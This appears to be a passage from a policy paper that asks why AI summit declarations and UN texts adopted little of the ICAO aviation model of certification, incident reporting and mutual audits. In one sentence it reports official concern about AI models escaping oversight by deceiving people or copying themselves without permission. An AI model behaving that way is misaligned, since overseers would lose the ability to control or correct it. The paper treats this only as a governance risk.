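At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced three texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation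 and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Sixteen companies made the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced in AGORA, 2024). The third summit met in Paris in February 2025, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published its closing statement with a list of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, a resolution proposed by 55 states. The *Global Digital Compact* followed in September. One of its five objectives is the international governance of AI, but most of the Compact concerns other subjects, such as internet access and data.

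For the two UN texts, the table covers the Assembly's list of AI safeguards and the Compact's AI objective.

| Text | Aviation or ICAO | Certification of states | Approval before release | Incident reporting | Near misses | Protection for reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | No | No | Testing only | No | No | No |
| Seoul Declaration | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement | No | No | External evaluations only | No | No | No |
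| Company commitments | No | No | The company decides | Outsiders report flaws | No | No |
| Paris statement | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| General Assembly resolution | No | No | Testing only | Users and third parties report | No | No |
| Global Digital Compact | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### Testing without a regulator's veto

Governments can adopt an aviation regulator's practice without mentioning aviation, and testing is the clearest example. At the Bletchley summit, they said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring safety, including through testing. Ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies met separately on the second day to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

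Four developers agreed during the summit to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted a late April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. An aircraft manufacturer that did not give the FAA's test pilots access to its aircraft would not get a type certificate, but the institute had nothing comparable to withhold.

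The company commitments come closer to the logic of type certification, which also starts from a limit on risk. Each company promised to assess a model's risks before release, set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

However, each AI company chooses its own threshold, judges the evidence and decides whether to release the model. The government of the country where it has its headquarters may contribute to the threshold "as appropriate". By contrast, the FAA issued the 737 MAX's certificate itself, even though it had delegated most of the work to Boeing. The AI companies also promised to share some unpublished information with their home governments. This loosely resembles aviation's reliance on the regulator of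 the manufacturer's country, but other governments gain no right to see the information or to check what the home government did with it.

The General Assembly came closest to incident reporting. It encouraged "feedback mechanisms" through which users and third parties could report technical vulnerabilities, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents". The companies promised to give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws in their models. A flaw reported before anyone exploits it is a hazard, and ASRS accepts reports of hazards. But neither text covers or protects an engineer who gives an AI agent the wrong permissions and notices just in time.

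The declarations do match aviation closely in one respect, their exclusion of military uses. A note in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The General Assembly's resolution and the Compact also exclude military uses. The Chicago Convention draws much the same line, and so would the IAIO. Governments would probably have made this exclusion without aviation's example, because they rarely invite outsiders to inspect their armed forces.

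### Six months after Bletchley

Trager and colleagues had hoped governments would agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit. Their milestones included settling which risks the organisation would cover, how it would write standards and how it would work with national regulators. Experts and officials from states with and without frontier developers would manage the process, with advice from all UN members.

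The UK had a more modest aim for the Bletchley summit, which was to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). By 2 May 2024, six months after the summit and less than three weeks before the leaders met in Seoul, governments had not agreed on an organisation.

The declarations made the most progress on naming the risks. The Bletchley Declaration warned of deliberate misuse and of problems in controlling AI, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The Seoul Ministerial Statement more specifically described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

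Progress on standards stopped earlier. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government called this a first step towards global standards. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories praise the earlier summits' work on safety but only "note" the voluntary commitments made there.

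Governments made no progress on how an international body should relate to national regulators, because they had not proposed such a body. The Seoul leaders wanted "interoperability" between national AI rules, meaning that different countries' rules should work together. In aviation, states achieve this by recognizing each other's certificates and undergoing audits, but the Seoul leaders adopted neither practice for AI.

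They did agree to build links between national AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the same ten countries and the EU as participants. The wider group of ministers planned to share test data and develop joint guidelines for safety testing. This is a sensible start because an ICAO-style auditor would need agreed tests before it could judge whether a national regulator was using them properly. EASA and the FAA are doing similar preparatory work on neural networks, with ICAO in a minor role. But safety institutes may have no power to make companies submit their models for testing, however good the tests are.

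### What the UN's advisers thought of ICAO

The summit declarations contain little about institutions, but *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, discusses ICAO directly.

The advisers called ICAO and its shipping counterpart, the IMO, an "imperfect analogy" for three main reasons. Transport technology is well established, while AI is still changing. Civil transport is easy to separate from military transport, but the same general-purpose AI model can have both civil and military uses. And ICAO works through national regulators that already exist.

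Later sections of the report were more positive, and called ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force "useful templates". The report favoured having industry and government experts write standards together, as they do in aviation, and combining audits by ICAO with audits by states. It also supported consequences for countries that do not comply. It gave the example of an aircraft that flies from New York to Geneva without a new safety audit.

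These views are compatible, because the advisers preferred to ask which functions AI governance needs before deciding which institution to copy. However, they wrote that ICAO "enforces via market access incentives and restrictions", which overstates its power, since the United States and the EU impose the restrictions. People who design an AI agency from this description might expect it to have powers that ICAO lacks.

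The advisers did not recommend a new agency. They found that the case for a body with powers to monitor and enforce had not been made, and that UN members had little interest in an expensive organisation. They thought this could change if developers came close to building systems that nobody could control, or if people released systems that nobody could trace to an owner. An agency could then borrow from ICAO and other bodies, and might write safety standards, investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations.

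For the time being, the advisers recommended regular talks at which governments could voluntarily share AI incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of their agencies to respond. This threshold would exclude the kind of near miss that aviation reporting systems collect, such as a wrong altitude that a controller corrects within 20 seconds. The advisers compared the proposal to how countries share information on nuclear safety and disease outbreaks, rather than to aviation.

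In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the advisers wanted. The Compact's AI objective does not include the incident exchange. Instead of adopting the advisers' proposed exchange for AI standards, governments asked existing standards bodies to work together.

The General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 and planned the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. According to AlgeriaTech, the panel has forty experts and is partly modelled on the UN's climate science panel. The panel assesses evidence about AI's risks, effects and opportunities, while the Dialogue brings governments and others together to talk. Neither body certifies states, so they draw more on the climate panel than on ICAO. Still, an assessment that most governments accept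 could help them agree on a safety standard later.

### Canada, the UK, Japan and South Korea

Canada, the UK, South Korea and Japan had good reasons to be interested in the ICAO model. Canada hosts ICAO's headquarters. The UK organised the first AI summit and ran the second with South Korea, and Japan led the G7 when it launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. All four also use models built by foreign companies, so they would benefit from some assurance that other governments supervise those companies properly.

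The joint texts backed by Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States do not promote an ICAO for AI. All five countries signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI and supported cooperation between safety institutes. Canada, Japan and South Korea also signed the Paris statement, which the UK and the United States refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025).

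A joint text contains only what every signatory could accept, so readers cannot tell from it whether Canada, for example, suggested an ICAO-style body and then dropped the idea. Early drafts, national position papers and interviews with negotiators would be much better evidence of that. The texts do show that the four countries put their public effort into testing and research, which they could begin without a treaty or the agreement of every large country.

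### Why governments took so little

The simplest explanation is that summit declarations are poorly suited to creating institutions. Officials have to find wording that dozens of governments can accept before the summit ends. The Bletchley Declaration uses the phrase "existing international fora" four times, which suggests that its drafters wanted to avoid appearing to create anything new. The Chicago conference, by contrast, lasted about a month and was meant to produce a treaty.

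Even with more time, a treaty may not produce quick results. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) reports that 18 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, but that none had ratified it by March 2026. Governments have created other AI institutions, such as the UN panel and the national safety institutes, but they seem most willing to do so when the institution has no authority over them.

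A shortage of domestic regulators is another good explanation for governments' lack of interest in common audits. Few governments at Bletchley had a regulator for frontier AI, so an ICAO-style auditor would have had little to audit. The EU's obligations for the most capable models began only in August 2025, after all seven texts. If this explanation is right, interest in common audits should grow as more countries set up regulators, and the EU should be among the first to ask how far it can rely on other countries' checks. If governments still show no interest once more of them have regulators, something else must be stopping them.

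The lack of agreed standards is closely related. The UN's advisers found that the number of AI standards from the main international standards bodies rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but that there was still no agreed definition or measure of "safety", "fairness" or "transparency". A state could meet several of these standards and an auditor could still be unable to tell whether its regulator kept dangerous models off the market. The ministers in Seoul evidently saw the problem, since they planned to work on risk thresholds. If governments agree on thresholds and still do not let anyone check how they apply them, the lack of standards will look more like an excuse for avoiding audits than something that prevented them.

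Rivalry between the United States and China must also have mattered. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but China did not sign the two government texts from Seoul and the United States did not sign the Paris statement. Neither is likely to welcome inspectors who might learn about its leading companies. But rivalry does not explain why the ten countries that adopted the Seoul Declaration failed to start a smaller scheme with the EU, since China was not among them. Trager and colleagues had suggested beginning with a small group for this reason. The Seoul group went further than the Bletchley countries on safety institutes but not on certification.

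Governments' attention also moved from safety towards investment and the benefits of AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noticed this shift in the speeches at Paris. The summits' names changed in the same direction, from the AI Safety Summit in 2023 to the AI Action Summit in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The shift probably helps explain why nothing of the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds appears in the Paris statement. It is a weak explanation for why governments did not mention certification or a regulator's approval at Bletchley, where safety was the purpose of the meeting.

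Nuclear comparisons may have drawn attention away from aviation. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and judged that nuclear models "appear dominant" in proposals about catastrophic risks. Hatz chose the works for their nuclear content, so their number does not show that nuclear comparisons are more popular than aviation ones. Hatz also points out that the EU's AI Act draws on product safety law instead.

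The summit declarations refer to neither the IAEA nor nuclear-style inspections, as they probably would if nuclear ideas had displaced aviation ideas in the negotiations. The Seoul ministers cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but only to reaffirm existing law. The nuclear comparison may have influenced how researchers and companies imagined an AI agency, but governments did not adopt that idea either.

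The habits of summit diplomacy and the lack of regulators and standards probably explain most of what happened at Bletchley. Rivalry made a worldwide scheme harder, and the turn towards investment weakened the follow-up. The drafts would be the best evidence for separating these causes. If one government proposed certification and another struck it out, the records might show whether the objection concerned cost, secrecy or the lack of a standard. If nobody proposed it, rivalry between the negotiators cannot be the direct cause.

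### Why silence is weak evidence

A declaration's silence about a model would mean more if governments normally named the models they favoured. They seldom do, as a simple calculation can illustrate. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a group of governments is open to an ICAO for AI or opposed to it. If they are open to it, there might be a 10% chance that their declaration mentions ICAO. If they are opposed, the chance might be 1%. After reading a declaration that does not mention ICAO, the probability that they are open to the idea is

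0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 47.6%

The silence has lowered our estimate by only 2.4 percentage points. Seven silent texts would count for more. If each were independent evidence about the same governments, the probability would fall to

0.90⁷ ÷ (0.90⁷ + 0.99⁷) = 34%

But the texts are not independent, because many of the same governments signed several of them and officials often reuse language from one summit at the next. If the assumed probabilities are about right, the true effect therefore lies somewhere between these two figures.

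The absence of an ICAO-style function from the declarations is stronger evidence of what governments would accept than the absence of ICAO's name, because governments that wanted to certify one another's regulators could have said so without mentioning aviation. They did not do so at any of several meetings between 2023 and 2025, which is decent evidence that they were not ready to accept certification then. It is hardly any evidence about whether certification would work, since a government may reject an inspection system precisely because it would be effective.
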